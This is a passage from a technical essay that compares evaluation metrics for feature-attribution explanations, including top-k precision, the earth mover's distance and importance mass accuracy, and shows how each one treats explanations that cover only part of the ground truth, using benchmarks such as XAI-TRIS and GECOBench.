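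The better defence compares error rates instead of pixel counts. Four false negatives are 50% of the ground truth, while four false positives are only 7% of the background. Each extra percentage point of false positives therefore lowers the score seven times as much as one of false negatives. Clark and colleagues wanted metrics that work when few features are important, and by this measure top-k precision does stress false positives. But a subset explanation loses the same number of marks whether its errors are expressed as counts or rates.

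### Smaller cut-offs and the pointing game

The identity holds only if the cut-off equals the size of the ground truth, k. With a smaller cut-off m, an explanation whose top m pixels include t correct ones has m − t false positives, k − t false negatives and a precision of t/m. It has k − m more false negatives than false positives, and precision does not account for this difference.

Such cut-offs are familiar from search engines. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a search whose first five results include three relevant documents, for a precision of 0.6. The number of other relevant documents doesn't matter, because the user only wants a few good ones.

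The T-only explanation scores 1 for any cut-off up to four. With ties broken at random, its expected score falls to 0.81 at five, 0.69 at six, 0.60 at seven and 0.53 at eight. The right cut-off for this explanation would therefore be the number of features the model used, which is unknown in the benchmark. A higher cut-off penalizes an explanation for correctly highlighting only the features the model used, and a lower one ignores false positives further down the ranking. At a cut-off of two, for example, an explanation could rank two pixels of the T first and the other 62 in any order and still score 1.

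The pointing game is the extreme case, with a cut-off of one. An explanation scores 1 if its single highest-scored pixel lies in the ground truth and 0 otherwise. Missed features don't lower the score as long as the top pixel is right, but nothing else in the heatmap affects it either. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image already does well on ordinary photographs.

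The result also depends on how a package handles ties for the highest attribution. *xaitimesynth* checks only one maximum, while Quantus, a widely used evaluation package, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the ground truth. The Quantus rule favours methods that give a whole patch of pixels the same attribution. If 16 pixels tie and only one lies in the ground truth, the explanation scores 1 under this rule, but would score 1/16 on average if the program picked one of the tied pixels at random.

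Quantus's description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists the pointing game, relevance rank accuracy and "top-k intersection" separately, although all three count correct pixels among the highest-ranked ones. Researchers sometimes report them together. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports that one method led another on 1,475 pet photographs by 5.4 percentage points in the pointing game, 2.4 in top-k intersection and 2.0 in relevance rank accuracy. The uncertainty interval was 2.9 to 7.8 points for the pointing game but only 1.7 to 2.3 for relevance rank accuracy, as expected, since the pointing game reduces each heatmap to a single yes or no. Agreement between the three is weaker evidence than agreement between separate metrics would be, because a method that ranks a few correct pixels first gains on all of them.

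## What does the earth mover's distance penalise?

Under top-k precision, a wrongly highlighted pixel costs the same whether it touches the T or lies in the opposite corner of the image. The earth mover's distance takes location into account. It treats an explanation as a pile of sand and measures how much work it would take to reshape the pile into the ground truth. (As with precision, both kinds of error in this section are relative to the ground-truth features.)

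### The cost of moving importance

Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, trace the idea to the mathematician Gaspard Monge, who imagined a worker shovelling a pile of sand into a given shape with as little total effort as possible. The effort for each shovelful is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. The plan that takes the least total effort is called optimal transport, and that total is the earth mover's distance.

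To compute the earth mover's distance, the explanation and the ground truth must have the same total importance. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of every importance score and scale the scores to add up to 1. They scale the ground truth to add up to 1 as well, so if it has k pixels, each should get 1/k.

Let sᵢ be the importance of pixel i after scaling, and let gⱼ be the target for pixel j, which is 1/k inside the ground truth and 0 outside it. A transport plan lists the amounts Pᵢⱼ that move from pixel i to pixel j. The amounts can't be negative, and they have to satisfy

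Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = sᵢ for every i, and Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = gⱼ for every j.

The left-hand condition means that all the importance leaves its starting pixel (or stays there at no cost, as Pᵢᵢ). The right-hand condition means that each pixel receives exactly its target. If dᵢⱼ is the straight-line distance between two pixels, the transport cost is

OT = the minimum of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ over all such plans,

and the EMD score is

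1 − OT / δ,

where δ is the largest distance between any two pixels, from one corner of the image to the opposite one.

Some papers report the distance itself instead, so lower scores are better. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023), which compares attribution methods on images with known ground truth, a perfect result scores 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same images and the same δ as XAI-TRIS but leaves out the "one minus".

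An explanation that highlights only a subset of the ground-truth pixels can't get a perfect score. If it gives one of the k ground-truth pixels no importance, 1/k of the total importance has to be moved there from at least one pixel away. An explanation that misses m of the k pixels therefore has an earth mover's distance of at least m/k. Peyré and Cuturi prove more generally that the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

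The earth mover's distance also penalises uneven importance, even if the explanation misses nothing. In *EXACT*, Clark and colleagues state that a score of 1 requires an explanation to cover the ground truth "perfectly and evenly". But the ground-truth pixels aren't equally informative. In the full-size images, the blurred rim of each shape carries a weaker signal than its interior, so on white noise the best linear classifier gives the rim less weight. A heatmap that reproduced those weights exactly would therefore score slightly below 1.

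### Ten positions in a row

A one-dimensional example shows how large the penalties can be. Ten features are in a row at positions 0 to 9, and the ground-truth features are at positions 1 and 8, each of which should receive half of the importance. The largest distance between two features is 9.

Suppose a model uses only position 1, which is enough to predict the label, and an explanation correctly puts all the importance there. To match the ground truth, half of that importance can stay, but the other half has to move seven positions to position 8. The earth mover's distance is therefore 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, and the score is 1 − 3.5/9 ≈ 0.61.

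If an explanation puts half of the importance on position 2 and half on position 7, neither of which is in the ground truth, each half moves one position. The earth mover's distance is then 1 and the score is 0.89. If every position gets a tenth of the importance, the distance is 1.4 and the score is 0.84. The fourth explanation in the table gives both ground-truth positions 0.4 and wrongly gives 0.2 to position 4. Half of that 0.2 moves three positions to the left and half moves four to the right, so the distance is 0.7.

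| Importance | EMD score | Expected top-2 precision | Importance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Half on 2, half on 7 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal on all ten positions | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 on 1, 0.4 on 8, 0.2 on 4 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.8 |

The only explanation without a false inclusion has the lowest EMD score, below both an explanation with no correct features and one that is uninformative because it treats every position alike.

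The valid subset also scores close to the worst possible. Putting all the importance on position 0 or position 9 gives the largest possible earth mover's distance, 4.5, so scores in this example can't fall below 0.5. The valid subset's score is less than a quarter of the way from 0.5 to 1.

Putting all the importance on position 4 also gives an EMD of 3.5, since half of it moves three positions and half moves four. Any other single position between 1 and 8 gives the same result. The EMD score is therefore the same for an explanation that finds one of the two ground-truth features and one that selects a position between them that contains neither.

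### Is the metric more lenient towards omissions?

The formula for the earth mover's distance does not play down omissions relative to false inclusions, and neither does top-k precision, despite Clark and colleagues' claim. Peyré and Cuturi show that the distance is symmetric, so swapping the explanation and the ground truth does not change it. Suppose the ground truth is positions 1 and 8, and the explanation puts all its importance on position 1. Its only error is an omission, and the distance is 3.5. If the ground truth is instead position 1 alone, and the explanation divides its importance equally between 1 and 8, its only error is a false inclusion, and the distance is again 3.5.

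The earth mover's distance penalises an explanation according to how far its importance has to move to match the ground truth. If the ground truth were positions 1 and 2, an explanation with all its importance on 1 would have a distance of 0.5 and score 0.94. If the ground truth were positions 1 and 4, it would score 0.83. Falsely included features are penalised in the same way, which is why the explanation with half its importance on 2 and half on 7 scores so well.

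For this metric, Clark and colleagues' claim holds when the ground truth is compact. Filling an omission requires moving importance at most from the far side of the ground truth, while wrongly placed importance may have to be moved across the whole image. In the RIGID problem, the shape is made of four blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Ignoring its blurred rim, no two of its pixels are more than about 13 pixels apart, and δ is about 89, so no subset explanation can score below about 0.85. Importance in a distant corner may have to be moved 60 pixels or more.

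In LIN and XOR, however, the ground truth consists of two shapes near opposite corners. If an explanation shows only the T, half of its importance has to be moved across the image to match the ground truth. If the centres of the shapes are 40 pixels apart, the earth mover's distance is about 20 pixels and the score is about 0.78.

A heatmap that leaves out one of the shapes can be faithful to an accurate model in LIN but not in XOR. It gets the same EMD score in both problems because they have the same ground-truth pixels.

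Researchers who predict where people look in a picture have tested this behaviour. They compare a predicted map with a map of where viewers' eyes came to rest. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a test that started from the true map, set a random 25%, 50% or 75% of its brighter pixels to zero, and measured how much each metric's score worsened. To make the metrics comparable, the paper expresses the loss as a percentage of the gap between the best achievable score and the score of a uniform map.

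| Pixels removed | Earth mover's distance | Area under the ROC curve | Overlap of the two maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 17% | 33% |
| 50% | 3% | 36% | 61% |
| 75% | 17% | 60% | 82% |

The earth mover's distance was the least sensitive of the seven metrics in the test. The removed pixels were scattered, so importance from a neighbouring pixel could fill nearly every gap with little penalty. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* also notes that the distance heavily penalises omissions far from any predicted importance. It would therefore barely penalise a model that relied on every other pixel of both tetrominoes, but would heavily penalise one that relied on a single tetromino, although each uses half of the ground truth.

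The same work notes that the metric rewards hedging. If people looked at several places, a prediction somewhere between them can score better than one that correctly identifies some of them. With two equally important places, as in the ten-position example, the two predictions only tie, but with three the in-between prediction can score better.

This could happen in a benchmark that Clark and colleagues describe in *EXACT*. It adds three to five artificial lesions to a brain scan, and a model has to decide whether they are round or irregular. All the lesions in a scan are of the same type, so a model could classify the scan from one of them. Suppose there are three lesions, small enough to treat as points, at the corners of a triangle with sides of 60 pixels. If an explanation highlights only one lesion, two-thirds of its importance has to move 60 pixels, so the earth mover's distance is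 40 pixels. If it highlights only healthy tissue in the middle of the triangle, all of its importance has to move 34.6 pixels, so the distance is shorter and the explanation scores higher.

### Why a subset beat an outline

In an appendix to *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues compare the EMD scores of four explanation strategies on an 8 by 8 image. Highlighting a subset of the ground truth scores higher than tracing its outline, which scores lowest of the four. They conclude that EMD penalises omissions less than precision does.

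That conclusion doesn't follow from the ranking, because top-k precision would also rank the subset above the outline. The shapes in these small images are one pixel thick, so an outline has to lie outside them and its precision is zero. Showing that one metric is more lenient than the other would require comparing how much each score drops for the same omission. In the ten-position example, the valid subset loses 0.39 under the EMD score and 0.44 under precision, but the two scales are hard to compare because EMD scores there can't fall below 0.5.

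The ranking makes sense geometrically when the ground truth is a single compact shape. An example is a T made of three pixels in a row and a fourth below the middle one. The largest distance in an 8 by 8 image is 9.9 pixels. The earth mover's distances below assume that each explanation spreads its importance evenly over the pixels it highlights.

| Explanation of a single T | Transport cost in pixels | EMD score |
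|---|---|---|
| The middle pixel and one end of the row | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| The middle pixel only | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| The eight pixels that share an edge with the T | 1.05 | 0.89 |

All the importance on the outline has to move at least one pixel. In the subset explanations, some of the importance is already in place and the rest doesn't have far to move, so even an explanation that marks a single well-chosen pixel scores better than the outline.

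The order reverses when the ground truth contains a second shape some distance away. *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) compares two texts by how far the words of one have to move to match the words of the other, in a space where similar words lie close together. It gives a quick way to estimate the earth mover's distance, by showing that it is never less than the distance between the two distributions' centres of mass. If an explanation highlights only the T, its centre of mass is in the T, while that of the ground truth lies halfway between the T and the L. If the shapes' centres are five pixels apart, the earth mover's distance is at least 2.5 pixels, and the score is about 0.75. An explanation that traces both outlines, with half of its importance around each, has an earth mover's distance of only about 1.05 pixels and scores 0.89. The subset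 therefore scores well below the outline, even though all the pixels it highlights are correct and none of the outline's are.

Clark and colleagues also note an apparent contradiction. The outline was the worst of their strategies, yet simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the model and presumably produce something like an outline, scored higher than many attribution methods on some problems. Distance probably explains this too. An outline misplaces all of its importance, but only by a pixel or so, whereas many attribution methods scatter importance over the background, so it has to be moved much further. The strategies in the appendix apparently did not include such scattering.

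The small penalty for near misses is awkward for a benchmark about suppressor variables, because the most useful suppressors tend to lie close to a shape. On the smoothed backgrounds of the full-size images, the noise at two points five pixels apart has a correlation of about 0.94, calculated from the width of the smoothing filter. An explanation that placed all its importance on suppressors five pixels from their targets would lose only about 0.06 from its score.

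Tolerating small shifts can be useful when the true locations contain measurement error, as they do in eye-tracking data. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* points out that a spatial metric's score worsens only gradually as this error grows. This reason doesn't apply to a synthetic benchmark, because its makers know the exact position of every planted pixel. One may still not want to fail attribution methods that produce coarse heatmaps for being a pixel off, but then the tolerance should be a deliberate choice.

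### When researchers tune explanations to the score

The treatment of subsets matters when researchers use the metric to choose between explanations. Gjølbye and colleagues, who developed a method that tries to remove importance from suppressor variables, write that false negatives "should be largely ignored", and they report a second metric for that reason. But they chose the settings of the attribution methods, such as the strength of a penalty or the size of the neighbourhood around an image, by minimising the earth mover's distance to the ground truth on validation images.

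In LIN, these two decisions conflict. Suppose the network relies on the T position alone. Settings that produce a faithful heatmap of the T then receive a penalty of about half the distance between the shapes. Settings that spread some importance to the L receive a smaller penalty, so the search would select them even though they describe the network less accurately. How often this happened depends on which features the networks used. XOR is less prone to this problem.

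*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) has a similar mismatch. They tested whether attribution methods improve when the data is first whitened, meaning transformed so that the pixels are no longer correlated. They define a correct explanation as one that highlights any subset of the tetromino pixels and nothing else. But they score explanations with top-k precision and the EMD score, which give many explanations that meet this definition scores well below 1.

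Their main finding is that three of the five transformations brought both scores nearly back to the level seen with uncorrelated backgrounds. They attribute this to less importance on suppressors, but importance that covers the tetrominoes more completely would produce the same result. The heatmaps look less scattered after whitening, which supports their interpretation, but neither score can separate the two effects.

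### Letting the importance settle anywhere in the ground truth

A small change to the definition removes the penalty for omissions. The modified metric below is derived from the formula above, and Clark and colleagues do not propose it.

The penalty comes from the requirement that every ground-truth pixel receive exactly 1/k. Suppose instead that the importance may end up in any distribution on the ground-truth pixels G, as long as none of it remains outside. Then no pixel of G has a quota to fill, and the cheapest plan sends each bit of importance to the nearest pixel in G. The cost becomes

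OT₁ = Σᵢ sᵢ d(i, G),

where d(i, G) is the distance from pixel i to the nearest ground-truth pixel, or zero if i is itself in the ground truth. This is the average distance to the ground truth, weighted by importance. For a subset explanation, every pixel with importance is already in G, so the cost is zero. Conversely, any importance outside G makes the cost positive. The score 1 − OT₁/δ is therefore subset invariant and reaches 1 only if there are no false inclusions.

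Kusner and colleagues prove the central step for words. They drop one of the two conditions on the transport plan to make the calculation faster, and show that the best plan then sends each word to its closest counterpart in the other text. They also show that this can't increase the cost, since every plan that met both conditions still meets the remaining one. The one-sided score is therefore never lower than the EMD score.

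| Importance | Cost, original | EMD score | Cost, one-sided | One-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on 1 | 3.5 | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |
| Half on 2, half on 7 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Equal on all ten positions | 1.4 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 on 1, 0.4 on 8, 0.2 on 4 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.93 |

The valid subset moves from last place to first. The second and third explanations keep their scores because moving their mass to the nearest ground-truth positions already put half of it at each position.

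It matters which condition one drops. Kusner and colleagues calculate the cost in both directions and take the larger result to approximate the original distance closely. Here that would bring the penalty back. The reverse cost measures how far each ground-truth position is from the nearest importance, and for the explanation with everything on 1 it is again 3.5. A benchmark could report the reverse cost separately as a measure of omissions, but even a trace of importance on every position would reduce it to zero.

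Semi-relaxed optimal transport is a middle course. Fukunaga and Kasai (2021), in *Fast block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe algorithm for semi-relaxed optimal transport*, define it as keeping one of the two conditions and replacing the other with a penalty for deviating from it. When it is used to transfer colours from one image to another, all of the source image's colours have to go somewhere, but the result need not use every colour of the reference image (*Smooth and Sparse Optimal Transport*, 2017). An explanation is in a similar position if all of its importance has to be accounted for but it need not cover every ground-truth feature.

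*CARROT* (2026) applies the idea to sorting the nodes of a network into groups whose sizes are unknown in advance. It treats the expected sizes as a soft preference, with a parameter ρ that sets its strength. Leaving out a smoothing term, the cost for an explanation would be

the minimum of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ + ρ KL(r ‖ g),

where r is the distribution of importance after the move and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if r equals the even target g and grows as they differ. It is infinite if any importance ends up outside the ground truth, so the plan still has to remove all false inclusions. A very large ρ gives the ordinary earth mover's distance, and a ρ near zero gives the one-sided cost.

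The explanation with everything on position 1 scores 0.92 at ρ = 1 and 0.70 at ρ = 7, compared with 0.61 under the ordinary metric. The parameter therefore controls how heavily the score penalises omissions, but the right penalty depends on whether the model used position 8, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

The one-sided score is perfect even for an explanation that highlights only one ground-truth pixel. Like the original metric, it penalises near misses only slightly, so positions 2 and 7 score 0.89. It also needs a meaningful distance between features, which pixels have but the columns of a table usually don't. Without one, the simplest choice is to set the distance between any two different features to 1. The one-sided earth mover's distance is then the share of importance outside the ground truth, and one minus that share is the importance mass accuracy.

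## Does scoring only the share of importance on true features solve the problem?

Importance mass accuracy is the share of an explanation's total importance that falls on the ground-truth features. If sᵢ is the score of feature i and G is the ground truth, then

M = Σ_{i in G} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|,

where the lower sum runs over all features. A score of 1 means that no importance lies outside the ground truth, and 0 means that all of it does. (False positives and false negatives in this section are again relative to the ground-truth features.)

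The measure has several names. Arras and colleagues introduced it as relevance mass accuracy, which Wilming and colleagues shorten to mass accuracy. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) calls it the attribution mass ratio, but also uses that name for a second quantity that involves no ground truth, and warns against comparing the two. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses "energy game" for the share of importance inside a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around an object. Other papers report the remainder, 1 − M, so that lower is better. Gjølbye and colleagues call this the importance mass error, and *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical images, calls it the false positive attribution rate.

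### Why an omission costs nothing

Suppose an explanation's importance shifts by an amount ε from one ground-truth feature to another.

- Numerator: Σ_{i in G} |sᵢ| − ε + ε, which is unchanged.
- Denominator: Σᵢ |sᵢ| − ε + ε, which is also unchanged.

M therefore stays the same. A series of such shifts can turn an explanation that covers the ground truth evenly into any subset explanation, so every subset explanation scores 1. This property is called subset invariance, and neither top-k precision nor the EMD score has it.

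In GECOBench, Wilming and colleagues illustrate the property with a four-word sentence whose first two words are the ground truth. An explanation gives the words importance of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1. It misses the second word, but its mass accuracy is 0.9. They describe the metric as de-emphasising false negatives, which is an understatement, because the missed word does not lower the score at all. The whole loss of 0.1 comes from the fourth word. Top-k precision would be only 0.5, because the fourth word ranks second.

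The dataset behind GECOBench shows why they wanted this property. Wilming and colleagues took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot descriptions of popular books and wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each. In one dataset they changed every gendered word, and in the other only the words that refer to the sentence's subject. For example, the female version of one sentence is "She touches the heart of her Aunt". The male version is "He touches the heart of his Uncle" in the first dataset and "He touches the heart of his Aunt" in the second. The ground truth in the female version is therefore "She", "her" and "Aunt" in the first dataset, but only "She" and "her" in the second.

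In both datasets, "She" is enough to determine the label, so an explanation that puts all its importance on that word could be exactly right. Its mass accuracy is 1, but in the first dataset its expected top-3 precision is 0.56, because two of the other six words have to fill the remaining places.

In *EXACT*, Clark and colleagues use the term "subset problem" for the points that a subset explanation can lose even when it is correct. They write that importance mass accuracy overcomes this problem while, unlike precision, still taking the whole explanation into account. They also call it a direct measure of false positive attribution, which is correct because 1 − M is the share of importance on features outside the ground truth. Gjølbye and colleagues adopted the importance mass error because they wanted false negatives to be "largely ignored", though the metric ignores them completely.

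### How little earns a perfect score

The table returns to the image of 64 pixels in which the T and the L cover four pixels each.

| Explanation | Importance mass accuracy | Top-8 precision |
|---|---|---|
| All eight ground-truth pixels equally | 1 | 1 |
| The T only | 1 | 0.53 |
| One pixel of the T | 1 | 0.22 |
| All 64 pixels equally | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Each ground-truth pixel four times as important as each background pixel | 0.36 | 1 |
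| The same explanation with every score squared | 0.70 | 1 |

An explanation that puts all its importance on one correct pixel scores as well as one that highlights exactly the full ground truth. When the ground truth is uncertain, the metric even favors highlighting as little as possible. If the absolute scores |sᵢ| add up to 1 and pᵢ is the probability that feature i belongs to the ground truth, the expected mass accuracy is Σᵢ pᵢ|sᵢ|. This is highest when all the importance is on the feature with the largest pᵢ, even if hundreds of others are almost as likely to be correct.

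The last two rows show a related weakness. Squaring the scores nearly doubles the mass accuracy because it enlarges the differences between high and low scores, but it doesn't change the ranking of the pixels or add any information about the model. Raising the scores to higher and higher powers would eventually leave all the importance on the top pixel. M would then approach 1 if that pixel were in the ground truth and 0 if it weren't, which is how the pointing game scores an explanation.

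This may have affected published results. Colour images have three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, and Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them. The methods that add up the squared scores gave the best mass accuracy.

*Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports a clearer case. It considered scoring explanations of 11,849 photographs by the share of importance inside the object's bounding box, but found this "not robust against extreme values". On one network, plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, came out best because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. *Restricting the Flow* instead uses top-k precision, with k set to the number of pixels in the box, which is robust against extreme values but also penalizes omissions.

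An explanation can also score 1 without using the model. In LIN, MULT and XOR, the shapes never move, so a program that returned one bright pixel inside the T position for every image would have perfect mass accuracy for every model, trained or untrained. The same program would fail in RIGID, where the shapes move. The fixed positions are the main cause, since a fixed map of both positions would also get full marks for precision and the EMD score. Mass accuracy only makes this easier, because one pixel is enough. This could matter for EXACT, where researchers submit attribution methods and the platform ranks them on leaderboards. Clark and colleagues keep the test images and their ground truth private, but users can download the training images, which show where the shapes are.

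Words also change position from sentence to sentence, but a fixed list of words can replace a fixed map. GECOBench includes a baseline called Pattern Variant, which scores each word by how its presence varies with the label across the dataset. It uses neither the model nor the sentence being explained, yet it outscored every attribution method that Wilming and colleagues applied to BERT, a widely used language model. They treat it as an upper bound for their benchmark. That is reasonable if the aim is to find informative words, but the best-scoring explanations in the benchmark do not describe any model.

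Comparing attribution methods with baselines that ignore the model helps reveal such problems. Clark and colleagues use four in XAI-TRIS: two edge-detection filters, random noise and the image itself. None of these contains information about where the shapes usually are, so a method could beat all four by learning the positions and still ignore the model. A stricter baseline would be the average ground-truth map of the training images. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) reports the scores its metrics give to several constant masks and to the ground-truth mask, which shows readers the range of possible scores. For mass accuracy, one constant mask is enough, because multiplying every importance score by the same number leaves the share unchanged.

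### Was the missing feature unused or hidden?

A T-only explanation has a mass accuracy of 1 in both LIN and XOR, but it can be faithful to an accurate model only in LIN. A mass accuracy of 1 therefore doesn't show whether an explanation includes every feature the model relies on, which is a problem for anyone who needs a complete list, for instance to search for shortcuts.

Researchers usually respond by reporting a second metric. Arras and colleagues pair mass accuracy with rank accuracy, Clark and colleagues add precision and the EMD score, and Gjølbye and colleagues use the earth mover's distance. Combining metrics distinguishes an explanation that only misses true features from one that also includes false ones, which precision alone barely does.

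But the second metric still can't show why an explanation is incomplete, and combining the results into a single ranking brings back the penalty for omissions. The average of mass accuracy and precision for the T-only explanation is 0.77, even if the model ignored the L. A more useful second metric would involve the model itself, as do the ablation tests in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, which replace the pixels an explanation ranks highest to see how the model responds.

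### Near misses and negative scores

Importance just outside the ground truth lowers mass accuracy as much as importance in the farthest corner. Mass accuracy is therefore stricter than the EMD score on suppressors close to a shape, which is an advantage in a benchmark about suppressors.

This strictness is less suitable for methods that produce coarse heatmaps. A RIGID shape covers 64 pixels, ignoring its blurred rim. A method that located the shape but could only highlight a 16-by-16-pixel square around it would score 64/256 = 0.25. The score also depends heavily on where the boundary of the ground truth is drawn. Clark and colleagues include pixels where the blurred shape has at least 5% of its maximum strength, and a different cut-off would change the scores. On photographs the boundary is often a bounding box, so importance on any background inside the box counts as correct. *Analyzing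 Classifiers* (2015) points out that the box around an aeroplane photographed during take-off contains a lot of sky.

Many attribution methods also give negative scores to features that count against the prediction. The definition above takes absolute values, as Clark and colleagues do, but some researchers set negative scores to zero instead. An example from Gjølbye and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Suppose that

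x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where s is the signal and d is noise. A model can recover the signal as x₁ − x₂, so its weights are 1 and −1. Only x₁ is related to the signal, while x₂ is a suppressor. If the weights serve as the explanation, the mass accuracy depends on how one treats the sign.

| Treatment of the scores 1 and −1 | Importance mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take absolute values | 1/2 = 0.5 |
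| Set negative scores to zero | 1/1 = 1 |
| Keep the signs | 1/0, undefined |

Setting negative scores to zero hides the false inclusions that a suppressor benchmark is meant to find. Taking absolute values reveals them but discards the direction of the evidence, so an explanation that presents the right features as evidence against the prediction, when they were evidence for it, still scores 1. *Attribution Through the Decoder* accepts this because it tests only where the importance lies.

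An explanation may also be zero everywhere, which makes the share 0/0. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps, produced all-zero heatmaps for some images, and they excluded those images. *Attribution Through the Decoder* adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so an all-zero heatmap scores 0. Excluding such images can inflate a method's average score, because the average then leaves out the images where the method failed to produce an explanation.

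### Comparing scores across datasets

An explanation that gives every feature equal importance has a mass accuracy equal to the fraction of features that are in the ground truth. This fraction, c, varies widely between datasets.

| Data | Ground truth | Chance level c |
|---|---|---|
| LIN, MULT and XOR, without the blurred rims | 512 of 4,096 pixels | 12.5% |
| RIGID, without the blurred rim | 64 of 4,096 pixels | 1.6% |
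| "She touches the heart of her Aunt", all gendered words | 3 of 7 words | 43% |
| The same sentence, subject words only | 2 of 7 words | 29% |

A score of 0.3 is 19 times the chance level in RIGID, but below chance for the sentence with three ground-truth words. Wilming and colleagues found generally lower scores on the subject-only dataset. They link this to the models' lower accuracy there, but the lower chance level probably contributes too.

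Adding features to the ground truth never lowers the score. Arras and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method, on questions about a single object. On average, 71% of the importance it assigned fell on that object, and more than 90% fell on objects of any kind.

The size of the target can change which method scores higher. On all the simple questions that the network answered correctly, plain gradients had an average mass accuracy of 0.49, and guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, had 0.58. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions about objects of more than 1,000 pixels, plain gradients had 0.82 and guided backpropagation had 0.76. They attribute the rise in both scores to easier questions, since small and partly hidden objects are harder to recognise. But a larger target also catches more misplaced importance, and mass accuracy can't distinguish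 between these two causes.

One way to adjust for chance is to rescale the score as

(M − c) / (1 − c),

which is 0 for an explanation that treats all features alike and 1 for one without false inclusions. *xaitimesynth* describes a correction for the ground truth's share of the data for its area-under-the-curve metrics, but not for mass accuracy. Its sample dataset plants a pattern in 30% of each time series, so an uninformative explanation would have a mass accuracy of 0.3.

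*Analyzing Classifiers* uses another adjustment, dividing the average importance of a pixel outside the bounding box by that of a pixel inside it. The paper uses this ratio to measure how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, which assumes that the explanation is right. A benchmark would instead count a high ratio against the attribution method, on the assumption that the model used only the planted features.

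The two adjustments can give very different impressions of the same results. Suppose half of an explanation's importance falls on the ground truth. The rescaled score is 0.43 in LIN and 0.49 in RIGID, so the results look similar. But the average ground-truth pixel is 7 times as important as the average background pixel in LIN, and 63 times as important in RIGID. Both adjustments depend only on M and c, so they preserve subset invariance, and an explanation that puts all its importance on a single pixel inside the T still gets the best possible score.

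## Do the rankings of explanation methods change with the metric?

An explanation that highlights only one of two planted shapes gets a full score on importance mass accuracy and about half on top-k precision. Attribution methods seldom produce such clear heatmaps, so the choice of metric may matter less in practice than in constructed examples. In published comparisons, the best and worst methods mostly keep their ranks when the metric changes, while those in the middle move up or down. The penalty for omissions explains only some of the exceptions.

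### Eleven methods under two metrics

Arras and colleagues made a detailed early comparison in 2020, using a network that correctly answers 98.2% of simple questions about computer-generated scenes. They scored the heatmaps for its correct answers by mass accuracy and by relevance rank accuracy, which is another name for top-k precision. They used both a narrow ground truth, which contains only the object that the question is about, and a wide one, which contains every object in the scene.

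| Method | Mass, one object | Rank, one object | Mass, all objects | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
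| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

For the narrow ground truth, the methods rank almost identically under the mass and rank metrics (rank correlation 0.94). Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the network's output back through the layers and divides it among their inputs, comes first under both, and the last four methods keep the same order. But SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, is fourth by mass and sixth by rank.

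The agreement is weaker for the wide ground truth (0.76). Adding objects to the ground truth can't lower mass accuracy, but it can lower rank accuracy. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.73, while its rank accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.34. A heatmap that shows only the object in question can be correct, since the question may not require the others, but it covers only part of the wide ground truth. The remaining places in the rank accuracy calculation then go to the next-highest pixels, which for SmoothGrad were mostly background. Integrated Gradients put about a quarter of its importance on the other objects, and its scores rose under both metrics.

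The metrics also disagree for reasons unrelated to omissions. On questions about objects of more than 1,000 pixels, plain gradients and Grad-CAM both have a rank accuracy of 0.55, but plain gradients have a mass accuracy of 0.82 and Grad-CAM has 0.29. Grad-CAM ranks many of the right pixels highly but spreads much of its importance elsewhere, which lowers its mass accuracy but not its rank accuracy.

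*AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tabular data. Its tasks have 20 features, and in the two tasks below, five of them carry information. The noise share is the share of importance assigned to the other fifteen, so lower is better.

| Method | Top-5 precision, linear task | Noise share, linear task | Top-5 precision, sparse task | Noise share, sparse task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.066 | 0.514 | 0.244 |
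| LIME | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
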